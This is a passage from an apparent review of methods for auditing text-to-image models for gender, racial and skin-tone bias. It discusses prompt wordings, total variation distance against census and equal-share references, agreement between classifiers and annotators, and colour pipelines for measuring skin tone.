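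Girrbach and colleagues had guarded against this problem by splitting each prompt's 200 images among five wordings: "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". The differences between wordings were small and roughly cancelled out, with "an individual" leaning most towards men. Their prompts also named an activity, place, object or job, which probably reduced the noun's effect, and they used different models. Auditors can use several wordings without generating more images, but they should publish the results for each wording separately in case the average hides a reversal like GPT Image's.

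### Moving the doctor to the park

Most profession audits prompt for a portrait with no setting, though people often ask for a scene. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested whether stereotypes persist when the person is shown outside the workplace. They prompted for 92 occupations, each with no setting, in a related setting and in an unrelated one, such as a doctor exercising in a park. With 18 prompts per occupation and ten images per prompt from each of four models (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image), they collected 66,240 images. They used a vision-language model to record 30 features of each image, including gender, clothing, tools and camera angle.

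Some gender stereotypes hardly changed. Across the three kinds of setting, dancers were female in 98% to 100% of images, depending on the model, and nurses in 99%. Carpenters were male in 97% to 100%. The researchers chose these examples from more than 96,000 labels to illustrate persistent stereotypes, so they don't show how often stereotypes persist.

For an overall measure, the team calculates how concentrated each feature is:

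BI = 1 − H / log k

Here k is the number of possible labels and H is the Shannon entropy of their shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. Bias intensity (BI) is 0 when all labels are equally common and 1 when only one appears. When the researchers pooled all occupations, BI averaged over all features rose from 0.452 with no setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. When they calculated BI for each occupation and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

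Both results can be true at once. Suppose every chef appears in a kitchen and every farmer in a field. Each occupation has one background, and the pool has two. If the auditor's prompts place them all in a park, each occupation still has one background, but the whole pool now shares it, so only the pooled score rises. Kolli and colleagues say that unrelated settings move occupations towards a shared default without strengthening each one's own stereotype. The score also doesn't separate stereotypes from fair descriptions, since images of welders in gloves raise it just as images of male welders do.

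They report that 93% of the associations between occupations and features stayed the same under rewording, meaning that a statistical test found no significant change. But the average label in the test appeared in only 1.2% of images, and such a test would miss most real changes in labels that rare, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Balestri's. For camera features, whose labels appeared in about 24% of images on average, 65% of the associations showed no significant change.

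The study left out settings that depend heavily on one culture's customs, because these could introduce their own stereotypes. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the study can't show whether models depict a nurse at a Diwali celebration differently from a nurse at a barbecue.

### Searching for the worst prompts

Any fixed list of prompts may miss the wordings that produce the strongest skew. The list can also look balanced overall because opposite skews cancel. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used set of hand-written profession prompts gave 53% men overall on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though many individual prompts were heavily skewed.

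Their method searches for skewed prompts automatically. A language model, under instructions to avoid any mention of gender or race, writes a prompt a word or part of a word at a time. At each step the program tries several continuations and starts generating images from them. Small classifiers read the image generator's internal activity and estimate how likely the picture is to show a chosen group, such as men. The program keeps the continuations with the highest score:

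score = log P(prompt) + λ × log(average probability of the chosen group)

P(prompt) is the probability that the language model would generate those words. This term keeps the text natural, while a larger λ puts more weight on the skew.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts from the language model alone gave 69% men, and the search raised this to 91%. On a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce bias, the search found prompts that gave 76% men, although the hand-written prompts gave a near-even 49%. Small additions to a prompt can have large effects. "Artist" alone gave 58% men, adding "focusing intently" raised that to 79%, and adding "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women.

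The results for race were weaker. On the original model, the search increased the share of Black people from 6% to 27%. On the fine-tuned version, the share reached only 19%, less than the 23% from the hand-written prompts.

Some of the discovered prompts aren't neutral. With a high λ, the researchers discarded 12% to 22% of the gender prompts for the original and fine-tuned models because they revealed the person's gender. One published example still mentions a doctor's commitment to "her patient's well-being". The search also needs access to the generator's internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI don't offer for their image models. Because the search looks for extreme cases, its percentages don't predict what an ordinary user will see. The search is better suited to checking whether a debiasing method has worked only on the prompts its developers tested.

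### Distance from a reference

Smith and colleagues divide the field's ideas of fairness into equal shares ("demographic parity"), shares that match real statistics ("proportional representation"), and equal image quality for every group ("performance parity"). The first two are reference distributions, and an auditor can measure the distance to either with the same formula. For more than two groups, a common choice is total variation distance:

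TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is a group's share of the images, Q(x) is its share in the reference, and the sum covers all groups. The result ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no group in common. It equals the share of images that would have to change group for the distribution to match the reference.

In Lee and colleagues' audit of doctors, the images differed from the US profession by 19 percentage points for White doctors, 6 for Black, 17 for Asian, 6 for Latino and 2 for everyone else. These gaps add up to 50 points, and half of that is a distance of 0.25. This means a quarter of the images would have to show someone from another group to match the profession.

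| Reference distribution | Lee and colleagues' images | A generator that matched the profession exactly |
|---|---|---|
| US physicians | 0.25 | 0 |
| Equal shares for the four named groups | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Under the equal-shares standard, a perfectly accurate generator would look badly biased.

Like ENTIGEN's diversity score, total variation distance has a floor in small samples. Even if a generator matched the profession exactly, the measured share of a group with true share p would be off by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/100) on average in a set of 100 images. Adding these errors for the five groups and halving the total gives a floor of about 0.06. With nine images, the floor would be about 0.2. It also depends on the reference: for five equal groups, it would be about 0.08 with 100 images.

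A fixed tolerance doesn't avoid the problem. *INFELM* (2025), an evaluation framework that can use official statistics as its reference, classifies a model as biased for a group if the group's share differs from the expected share by more than a fifth of that expected share. The tolerance is 12.6 percentage points either way for White doctors, who make up 63% of US physicians, but only 1.2 points for Black doctors, who make up 6%. In a sample of 100 images, a generator whose underlying shares match these figures would pass for Black doctors only if it produced 5, 6 or 7 of them. By chance, it would fail about 53% of the time for Black doctors and about 1% of the time for White doctors.

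### Jobs, places and surnames against the US census

Mucher and colleagues used total variation distance in the most detailed comparison with US census data so far. Their prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore" or "A person with the last name Charles", name an occupation, a place or a surname. The prompts don't mention race, but each of these attributes is statistically linked to it. US courts and agencies have long accepted such proxies as evidence of discrimination in employment, housing and voting.

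The census also supplies a different racial mix for each surname and place, so a generator that drew the national average every time would do badly. The researchers chose 50 prompts in each family by sampling those in which each racial group was most strongly represented. Every prompt asked for a photorealistic, ID-style portrait of one person. Three models, Flux Schnell, Imagen 4 Fast and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, each produced 100 images per prompt, or 45,000 across the 150 prompts. Gemini assigned each image to a racial group, and the team checked a sample of its labels by hand.

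| Average distance from census shares | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |

All of these are far above the floor of about 0.06, so sampling noise explains little of the mismatch. Labelling errors may explain some of it, since Gemini labelled more people as Hispanic than the human checkers did.

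The paper's 95% intervals are narrow, such as 0.309 to 0.320 for Flux Schnell, but they seem to reflect only chance variation between images. Distances also varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.174 for Flux Schnell, so a different selection of 150 prompts could easily have moved its average by 0.03. Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast are therefore too close to rank, while Stable Diffusion is clearly further from the census.

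Which groups the models over- or underrepresented matters more than this ranking. All three models underrepresented Black people. Imagen 4 Fast was the worst: Gemini labelled only 172 of its images Black, about 1% of the 15,000 requested. It underrepresented Black people whenever their census share was above 5%. It also drew too many White people, while Stable Diffusion drew too few and overrepresented Asian people in some occupations, including CEOs. The three models did well on surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, where the distance was below 0.1. They did much worse on surnames that many Black Americans have, such as Charles.

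Stable Diffusion's last place depends on using the US census as the standard. Mucher and colleagues note that its output looks more like the world's population, which has a far larger share of Asian people than the US population. Someone in Singapore might reasonably prefer it to the other two models.

### German job titles and German statistics

Whether an audit finds exaggeration can depend on which country's statistics it uses for comparison. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) generated 21,140 images of people in 151 occupations with five models, using English and German prompts. They compared the gender results with 2024 figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Earlier work using US statistics had found that generators exaggerate gender gaps, but Klassert and colleagues did not find this with the German figures. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground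 2.5 produced a smaller share of men than the German figures showed.

This is weak evidence that the models are accurate. The agency reports broad sectors, which the researchers could match only roughly to their own six categories. The German totals also appear to include prompts with the feminine job title, such as "Buchhalterin" for a female accountant, which specify a woman. A literal translation of a neutral English prompt may not be neutral, because the ordinary title, "Buchhalter", is grammatically masculine. With such titles, Playground 2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated more than 80% men.

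For ethnicity, the researchers instead measured how far the results were from equal shares. The people in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images were 68% white with English prompts and 97% with German ones, and the share for FLUX.1-dev rose from 87% to 94%. By that standard, the German results are much worse. A German user who expected pictures of people in Germany might consider part of that increase accurate, but the audit can't measure how much without ethnic statistics for these jobs.

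### The case for each standard

Equal shares are practical because they require no real-world statistics and apply to objects, such as scarves, as easily as to professions, such as surgeons. They also avoid making the results of past exclusion a target. Mucher and colleagues point out that only 5% of US lawyers are Black, so if a generator matched the profession, a Black child would see someone who looked like her in about one in twenty of its pictures of lawyers.

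A weakness of the equal-shares standard is that it depends on which groups the auditor chooses. With four racial categories, the target for each is 25%, and adding a fifth lowers it to 20%, though the images haven't changed. Equal shares also make little sense when the prompt implies a particular population, such as Wehrmacht soldiers, whom Gemini depicted as racially diverse.

People who want a picture of the world as it is have good reason to prefer accuracy as the standard. This standard also distinguishes a generator that reflects inequality in a profession from one that exaggerates it. But it depends on a country, a year and a set of official categories, and the statistics are available for only some prompts. Mucher and colleagues use the census as a reference but explicitly decline to call it the ideal. They also have a legal reason for only reporting differences from it. As they read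 US constitutional law, a public body that required AI companies to meet racial targets might be compelling speech, while a factual audit is easier to defend.

Even where statistics exist, they can be a bad target. Nizam and Davis included prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime" and "a person without stable housing", but refused to use arrest or poverty figures as the goal because these reflect policing and other social conditions. A generator that matched arrest records would reproduce those conditions in its pictures of suspects.

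Their alternative lets the user set the target, which can be equal shares, the statistics of a country or the world, or any other mix. A language model looks up the figures, gives its sources and a confidence score, and writes prompts for the groups in the target proportions. If it finds no reliable figures, the system aims for equal shares of six skin types. In a test that targeted equal shares of the demographic groups, the proportion of people with the two darkest skin types in images of high-status jobs rose from under 2% to 30%.

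The system can fully check its own results only when the target is a set of skin tones. Labour statistics use racial categories, but Nizam and Davis measure skin tone in the images because they don't think race can be read reliably from appearance. For targets based on statistics, they can show only that the skin tones moved in the expected direction. The language model may also supply wrong figures, and the images would then reflect those errors.

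A larger problem is that measuring error against a user-set target doesn't test whether the target itself is fair. Someone who asked for only light-skinned doctors and got them would have an error of zero. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could use the method to exclude groups, but say only that it makes the choice visible. That visibility makes a user-set target reasonable for a school or publisher that has to defend its choice publicly, but it is a poor standard for judging a generator that millions of people use without choosing any target.

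An auditor can publish the group shares for each prompt alongside any distance score, so readers who reject the auditor's standard can recalculate the result with their own, as with the doctors above. A total variation distance alone doesn't allow this, because very different sets of images can have the same score.

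## Assigning depicted people to racial and ethnic groups

Recalculating an audit with a different standard only helps if the published group shares are sound, and for race those shares depend on several decisions. The auditor chooses a list of groups, shows each image to people or a classifier, settles any disagreement, and records either a group or "unclear". One auditor might count a generated man with olive skin and dark hair as Latino, another as White and another as Middle Eastern, while a fourth might leave him out because viewers disagreed.

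### What a correct label means

A generated face has no true race, so researchers who report that a classifier is 95% accurate on such faces have compared its labels with some substitute for the truth. The figure means little unless the reader knows what substitute they used.

The most defensible substitute is the judgement of viewers. An audit is about what people will see in the pictures, so a label can count as correct if it matches the one that a specified group of viewers choose from a specified list. Who the viewers are matters because racial categories differ from place to place. *BiasIG* used ten trained annotators, of whom three were Chinese, two White, two Black or African, one Latino, one Malaysian and one Indian. Mucher and colleagues relied on two members of their own research team.

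Other researchers treat the group named in the prompt as the correct label. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, used FLUX to generate portraits for every combination of six racial groups and two genders, and marked a classifier correct if it named the group in the prompt. This takes little effort, but it tests the generator and the classifier together. If FLUX draws a "Hispanic woman" whom most viewers would take for Indian, a classifier that labels her Indian is marked wrong. These portraits are probably also easier to label than the faces in an audit, because naming a group in the prompt pushes the picture towards a typical example of that group.

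### From a face to a label

Sambandham and Schön tested three tools that auditors often use. FairFace is a neural network named after its training data, a collection of 108,501 Flickr photographs chosen for racial balance. It sorts faces into seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. A separate program crops the picture to the face, FairFace gives each group a probability, and the auditor records the most probable group. DeepFace, a collection of networks trained on several sets of portraits, works in much the same way.

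CLIP, the text-matching model that ENTIGEN used for gender, has no built-in list of groups. The auditor writes a description of each group and labels the picture with the group whose description matches it best. This makes the groups easy to change, but the labels depend on the wording. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, averaged six to eight descriptions per group, including "a portrait of a dark-skinned Black person" and "a photo of a light-skinned European person". With these descriptions, skin tone helps decide the racial label, so an auditor who compared skin tones between the groups would find a difference that the descriptions had partly created.

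On the FLUX portraits, FairFace's race label matched the prompt 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.4% for DeepFace and 84.8% for CLIP. FairFace and CLIP classified gender without error.

Some auditors prompt a general vision-language model to classify the people depicted. Mucher and colleagues prompted Gemini to pick one category. Onoda and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL with a separate yes-or-no question about each group and recorded the group with the most confident yes. Other teams train a model for the task. BiasIG uses a version of InternVL, a vision-language model, fine-tuned on FairFace's photographs. In *HoloFair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on FairFace, other photographs and about 20,000 generated portraits, and allowed it to give no label when its confidence was low.

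Many of these labellers learned the boundaries between groups from the same source, FairFace. Even the online workers whom Naik and Nushi hired saw 37 labelled FairFace examples. When Naik and Nushi compared the workers' results with FairFace's across occupations, the correlation was 0.98 or higher for the share of Black people and 0.87 to 0.89 for the share of White people. The shared examples may have raised these figures. Correlation is also a lenient test, since a classifier that found only half the Black people in every occupation would still score 1. The generators drew too few people from the other five groups to calculate correlations.

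### How often labellers agree

Mucher and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of two human raters on 300 randomly chosen images from their audit. Kappa was 0.786 between the two raters and averaged 0.715 between Gemini and each rater. Even a classifier that copied one rater perfectly would have scored only 0.786 against the other, so much of the disagreement comes from the task and would remain with a better classifier.

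Agreement was much lower for the Hispanic category, with a kappa of 0.463 across the three labellers. When they disagreed about it, the competing label was White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%. The audit's Hispanic shares are therefore weak evidence, and its White shares are somewhat uncertain too. The check also provides little evidence about rare groups. Imagen 4 Fast generated so few people whom Gemini labelled Black that a random sample of 300 of the audit's images would include about one of them.

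In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, annotators agreed only slightly less on race (kappa 0.74) than on gender (0.82), perhaps because they sorted nearly everyone into just three racial groups: Asian, Black and White. At least two annotators reviewed each image, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it also means that a face viewers see differently gets a single label, just as an unambiguous face does.

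Agreement was lower in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), which used more groups to label the people in a huge collection of captioned web images. Two annotators checked 648 pictures using FairFace's seven groups and "unclear". Their kappa was 0.654 with each other and 0.638 on average with the researchers' classifier. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The pictures were mostly photographs of real people, so the difficulty is not limited to generated faces. The classifier scored 87.4% on its own test set, but the researchers built that set from pictures on which three vision-language models agreed, which removed many hard cases.

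BiasIG's labeller, a fine-tuned version of InternVL, has the most impressive result. On 1,000 generated images labelled by BiasIG's ten annotators, fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with the annotators on race from 74.3% to 98.6%. Agreement on gender was 100% both before and after. But BiasIG has only four racial groups, with no Hispanic or Middle Eastern category, so the test left out the distinctions that people find hardest. BiasIG also claims that the labeller surpasses human consensus in ambiguous cases, but a test scored against human labels can't show this.

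Without human labels, researchers can at least check one classifier against others. Onoda and colleagues trained image generators to produce a wider range of people, using CLIP's labels as the reward. A generator trained this way might learn to increase its reward without making its images look more diverse, so the researchers also labelled the images with Qwen2.5-VL and FairFace.

Pairs of classifiers had a kappa of only 0.37 to 0.45 on images of people in various occupations generated by the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Across the untrained and trained versions, all three classifiers agreed on 53% to 80% of the images that FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian, but on only 14% to 26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino. The table shows the study's fairness scores converted to total variation distance from equal shares of five groups.

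| Classifier | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Before training, the choice of classifier alone changed the distance by 0.17, more than the 0.14 gap between the best and worst generators in Mucher and colleagues' audit. The improvement after training is still large with all three classifiers. Comparing two versions of a generator with the same classifier is therefore much more reliable than reporting how far a single generator is from its target.

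Onoda and colleagues also tested CLIP on labelled photographs from FairFace, where it classified 212 of 500 White people as Latino. At that rate, it would classify about 35 of the 82 White doctors in Lee and colleagues' audit as Latino. The human raters found one Latino doctor in the whole set. Onoda and colleagues sensibly decline to draw conclusions from CLIP's White or Latino shares alone.

Gender audits can tolerate more labeling error than racial audits. In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), one of the researchers checked DeepFace's gender labels on 50 images and agreed with 48. They acknowledge that the check is small, but argue that labeling errors could hardly turn an even split into a result of 76.4% men. This argument is reasonable for two large groups, but it would not work for a racial group that makes up 1% or 2% of the images, because the people mislabeled as members of that group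 could outnumber its real members even if they were only a small fraction of the majority.

Classifiers agree much more closely on the race of generated faces when the prompt names it. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a test on 1,832 faces from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace and CLIP named the prompted race about 95% of the time and DeepFace 88%. Agreement among the three was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The test used only four racial groups, while Onoda and colleagues used five and did not name race in their prompts, which is closer to what most audits do. Their images were also mostly of White people, which tends to lower kappa.

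### Groups that drop out of the count

Sambandham and Schön started with six racial groups. FairFace often labelled the Hispanic and Middle Eastern portraits as Indian, so they dropped both groups and kept White, Black, Asian and Indian. The researchers behind the test on 1,832 faces later dropped the same two groups, citing the confusion that this and other work had reported. Both teams then measured how evenly a generator's images were spread over the remaining four groups, so a generator that never drew a Hispanic or Middle Eastern person could get a perfect score.

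| Study | Groups counted | Treatment of other or uncertain faces |
|---|---|---|
| Naik and Nushi | FairFace's seven | Excluded if three workers gave three answers |
| Onoda and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Latino | With FairFace, Middle Eastern probability deleted and the rest rescaled |
| Chen and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Others | Classifier can abstain |
| Mucher and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino, Other | Native and Pacific Islander people go into "Other" |
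| *BiasIG* | White, Black, East Asian, South Asian | Labeller tries again after "unknown"; image discarded if it keeps failing |
| Sambandham and Schön | White, Black, Asian, Indian | Hispanic and Middle Eastern groups dropped |
| *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* | White, Black, Asian | Rarer labels recorded but left out of the totals |

Some of these choices have principled reasons. BiasIG's developers exclude Hispanic people because they regard the category as an ethnicity that includes people of many appearances, so a labeller could identify them only by relying on stereotypes. Mucher and colleagues accept that Hispanic is not a racial category but include it because the US has a large Latino population. For an audit of a generator used in the United States, unreliable numbers for such a large group, with a clear warning, seem more useful than no numbers.

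Dropping a group can also change the results for the groups that remain. Suppose FairFace gives a face a 60% probability of being Middle Eastern, 25% White and 15% Latino. Onoda and colleagues' rule drops the Middle Eastern probability and rescales the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%, so the face counts as White. If a generator drew many such faces, the measurement would overstate its share of White people.

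Leaving people out of the totals has a similar effect. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* reports that when FLUX.1-dev was asked for a diverse set of ten nurses, 83% were White and 17% Asian. With at most ten images, only five White nurses and one Asian nurse would give these percentages, so four nurses seem to be missing from the total. If those four had rarer labels such as Latino or Middle Eastern, the White share of all ten nurses was 50%, and the prompt may have worked much better than the published figure suggests.

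Majority voting removes ambiguous faces more selectively. Naik and Nushi's rule excludes an image if three workers give three different answers. If 100 faces each had a 40% chance of looking Latino to a worker, a 40% chance of looking White and a 20% chance of looking Middle Eastern, the rule would on average label about 35 of them Latino, 35 White and 10 Middle Eastern, and exclude about 19. The Middle Eastern share would fall from 20% of the votes to about 13% of the labelled faces. A face that nearly everyone sees as White would almost never be excluded. Auditors can avoid this loss by publishing all three votes for each image, which also shows readers how uncertain each label was.

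"Unclear" can mean that the face is hidden, that viewers disagree, or that none of the groups fits. The first problem calls for a new image, the second for more viewers, and the third for a longer list of groups. CLIP, as auditors usually set it up, never answers "unclear" because some description always matches best. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier chose "unclear" more often than their annotators did, and the researchers preferred this caution to guessing. It is the better default, provided that the auditor reports how many images were labeled "unclear".

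### Whether to label race at all

Critics object that racial labelling reifies race, treating a social convention as a natural fact. Sorting faces into four or seven groups implies that the groups have clear boundaries and that anyone can identify them from a photograph. Mucher and colleagues concede much of this, writing that race has no scientific definition. Girrbach and colleagues call the assignment of identity categories "ethically fraught" and release their labels and classifier only on request. This precaution matters because a classifier built to audit images also works on photographs of real people.

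Researchers who label race reply that they can't measure a disparity between groups without first identifying the groups. Girrbach and colleagues describe missing labels as a major barrier to tracing where models get their biases. Once they had labels, they found that people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared disproportionately often with crime-related content in the training images, and they could identify the pattern for Middle Eastern people only because the labels included that category.

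Mucher and colleagues add a legal argument. In their reading of the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on university admissions, the harm lay in reducing applicants to their race and handing out opportunities on that basis. An audit classifies people to investigate bias and doesn't hand out opportunities. US law already accepts similar investigations, such as tests for housing discrimination, and New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. This shows that an audit can be lawful, but the worry about reification remains.

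The objection has less force for generated images than for photographs, because no real person is mislabelled. There is therefore a good case for labelling when auditors describe the labels as perceived race, say who assigned them and report uncertain cases. The case is weakest when an audit leaves groups out. Readers of an audit that omits Latino and Middle Eastern people still learn to sort faces by race, but the audit can't reveal disparities that affect those two groups. Auditors can avoid some of these problems by comparing whole sets of images without labelling anyone, but then they can't tell which group is missing.

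## Measuring skin tone

Auditors can measure skin tone instead of race, or alongside it. Software can measure colour from pixels without anyone having to decide who counts as Latino, which seems to avoid much of the trouble with racial labels, though the auditor still has to choose which pixels to read, how to correct for lighting and which scale to use. People who judge skin tone by eye also disagree with one another.

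### Scales and colour coordinates

Computer-vision researchers have most often used the Fitzpatrick scale, which Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced in dermatology in 1975 to predict how skin would react to ultraviolet light. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, explain that doctors assigned a type by looking at skin, hair and eyes and asking about past sunburn. The scale started with four types, and Fitzpatrick later added types V and VI to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Critics still consider it skewed towards lighter skin.

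The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale to cover a wider range of skin tones, and Google released it in 2022. Annotators see ten colour samples, as flat patches or shaded spheres, and pick the one closest to the skin of the person in the picture. Ten steps is a compromise, because Schumann and colleagues think the 36 shades in an older chart by Felix von Luschan would be too many for annotators to tell apart reliably.

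*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) points out that neither the Fitzpatrick nor the Monk scale specifies how far apart its steps are. In the colour values Google publishes for the Monk scale, tones 1 to 3 are almost equally light (L* between 92 and 94) and differ mainly in how yellow they are, but L* drops from about 78 at tone 5 to about 55 at tone 6. Averaging Monk tones therefore treats a slight yellowing and a large drop in lightness as equal steps.

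Continuous measures avoid steps altogether. Besides lightness, CIELAB has two colour coordinates: a* runs from green to red and b* from blue to yellow. Mucher and colleagues combined these into a hue angle and a chroma, which measures how strong the colour is:

h = arctan(b* / a*)

C* = √(a*² + b*²)

A hue angle of 0° is red and 90° is yellow. Another common measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), which is higher for lighter skin:

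ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

ITA leaves out a*, so two faces that differ only in redness get the same value. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) blame this omission for systematic errors in datasets that assign tones by ITA.

### From a portrait to a tone

Balestri built one of the more careful colour pipelines for generated images. It has five main steps.

1. Find the face. A detector locates the largest face in the picture and rotates it to a standard position.
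2. Select the skin. A program places 468 landmarks on the face, and the pipeline keeps the cheeks, jaw, nose and forehead while cutting out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. It estimates where the forehead ends so as to avoid the hair.
3. Correct the lighting. Balestri does this before selecting the skin. The program evens out local contrast in L* and blends the result half and half with the original picture. It then takes the brightest background pixels as white and shifts all the colours to match.
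4. Average the colour. The program sorts the skin pixels into four clusters of similar colour and averages the largest clusters until they cover at least 36% of the skin. This reduces the influence of glare and deep shadow.
5. Map the average to a scale by finding the reference colour closest to it in CIELAB.

Suppose the average colour of a face is L* 68, a* 12 and b* 22. The hue angle is arctan(22/12), or about 61°, and the chroma is about 25. The ITA is arctan(18/22), or about 39°. The straight-line distance in CIELAB is 13.1 to Monk tone 5 and 14.4 to tone 6, so the face counts as tone 5.

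If the lighting correction had left the same face two points darker, at L* 66, its ITA would fall only to 36°, but the distances would become 14.7 and 12.6, and the face would count as tone 6. Colour correction can matter as much as lightness. For a very light face with L* 85 and a* 4, lowering b* from 16 to 8 changes the nearest tone from 4 to 2 at the same lightness. A yellow wall behind the face could cause such a change, because the program would treat the wall as white and remove yellow from the skin.

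The choice of distance formula can also change the tone assigned to a face whose colour lies between reference colours. Balestri's paper describes straight-line distance in one place and CIEDE2000, a revised formula that weights the coordinates differently, in another.

Mucher and colleagues used a simpler method. They found the skin with a network that divides a portrait into regions, then averaged all the skin pixels without correcting for lighting. They warn that lighting and shadows can affect their results, but their method avoids errors from a faulty correction.

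### Two generators with White defaults

Balestri applied the pipeline to all 3,200 images from the test of four wordings for a person. DeepFace assigned the racial labels. The table combines the results for the four wordings, except where it gives a range from the lowest average to the highest.

| Measure | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled Latino or Middle Eastern | 4.1% | 0.4% |
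| Labelled Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Average Monk tone (10 is darkest) | 4.16 to 5.14 | 3.42 to 3.85 |
| Average PERLA tone (11 is lightest) | 7.82 to 8.68 | 8.75 to 9.05 |
| Fitzpatrick types I and II | 55% | 92% |
| Fitzpatrick types IV to VI | 15% | 0.3% |

The two models would look nearly identical in an audit that measured only race, but the people in Gemini's images scored about one step darker on the Monk scale on average. All three skin tone scales ranked the models in the same order. Some of the Monk difference may come from yellowness, because the lighter steps differ partly in how yellow they are, but Gemini's larger share of people with Fitzpatrick types III and IV suggests that they were also darker.

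Skin tone and racial labels can diverge because "White" covers a wide range of complexions, and a racial classifier also responds to facial shape and hair. About 245 of Gemini's images had a measured Fitzpatrick type of IV or darker, but DeepFace gave only 65 of the 1,600 people a label other than White. DeepFace therefore labeled as White at least 180 people who had medium or dark skin by the pixel measure.

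DeepFace labelled 38 people in GPT Image's output Black, but only four of the model's 1,600 images measured as type IV or darker. At least 34 of the 38 must therefore have measured as type III or lighter. Either DeepFace was wrong about most of them, or the colour pipeline measured them as lighter than a viewer would judge them. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, but human labels for those 38 images probably would.

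Balestri suggests that makeup partly explains the difference in tone. Gemini drew mostly women, often with blush and warm contouring on their cheeks. The skin mask includes the cheeks, so this makeup makes the measured colour redder and can push it towards a darker tone. Men more often appeared in flat or cool light. The averages don't fit this explanation very well, though. GPT Image drew mostly women for "someone" and almost only men for "a human being", but its people were slightly lighter for "someone", at 3.42 compared with 3.50. Gemini drew almost only women for both "a person" and "someone", but the averages were 5.14 and 4.49. Makeup may well affect individual measurements, but something else must have caused much of the variation.

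The lighting correction could also affect the gap between the two generators, widening or narrowing it if they tend to use different backgrounds. Balestri writes that without the correction, warm lighting would make skin measure darker and hide how light the default is. This is plausible, but the paper gives no before-and-after figures, which would let readers check both effects.

### How closely people agree

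Human annotators can allow for lighting in ways that a pixel average can't. To test how well they do this, Schumann and colleagues photographed 19 people, whose skin tones covered the whole Monk scale, in different poses and lighting. Five trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled each of the 1,515 photographs.

Annotators within each region agreed closely. The researchers measured agreement with intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between the people pictured rather than between annotators. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 across regions when they grouped the labels by person, and from 0.82 to 0.95 on a set of badly lit pictures. But annotators in different regions labelled the same people differently, by more than chance would explain. An earlier test gives an example, though it is only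 suggestive because it had just five photographers in India and five in the United States. For one person in the set, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans tones 5 to 7.

When the researchers pooled the labels from all five regions, the median was within one tone of the reference label for 18 of the 19 people. Monk, who is one of the paper's authors, approved the reference labels, so this result shows that trained annotators can learn to use the scale as he intended, but not that his labels are right. The paper recommends ten annotators per image, two in each of five regions, or five annotators if the image is well lit. It also suggests using annotators from the region where people will use the system, if the auditor knows it.

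That advice suits image generators. A generated person has no real complexion independent of the lighting, just as a generated face has no true race, so it makes sense to measure the skin tone that the generator's audience would perceive.

To study how task design affects skin tone annotation, Barrett and colleagues asked 165 annotators in the United States to mark the lightest and darkest plausible tone for each picture on a continuous line, with either Fitzpatrick or Monk colours printed below it. The choice between Fitzpatrick and Monk colours had no significant effect on how well annotators agreed. They agreed more on pictures with faces than on close-ups of skin, and reversing the direction of the line, from light to dark or dark to light, affected how wide a range each person marked.

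Seeing a face may help annotators judge skin tone because it gives them more information about the lighting. But Barrett and colleagues suggest that annotators may infer race from the face and let it influence the tone they choose. In their review of 50 computer-vision papers that labelled skin tone, four used racial terms as tone categories, including one with a category called "Asian-skin". Only nine of the 50 described their labelling process clearly, analysed uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone.

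### Neighbouring tones

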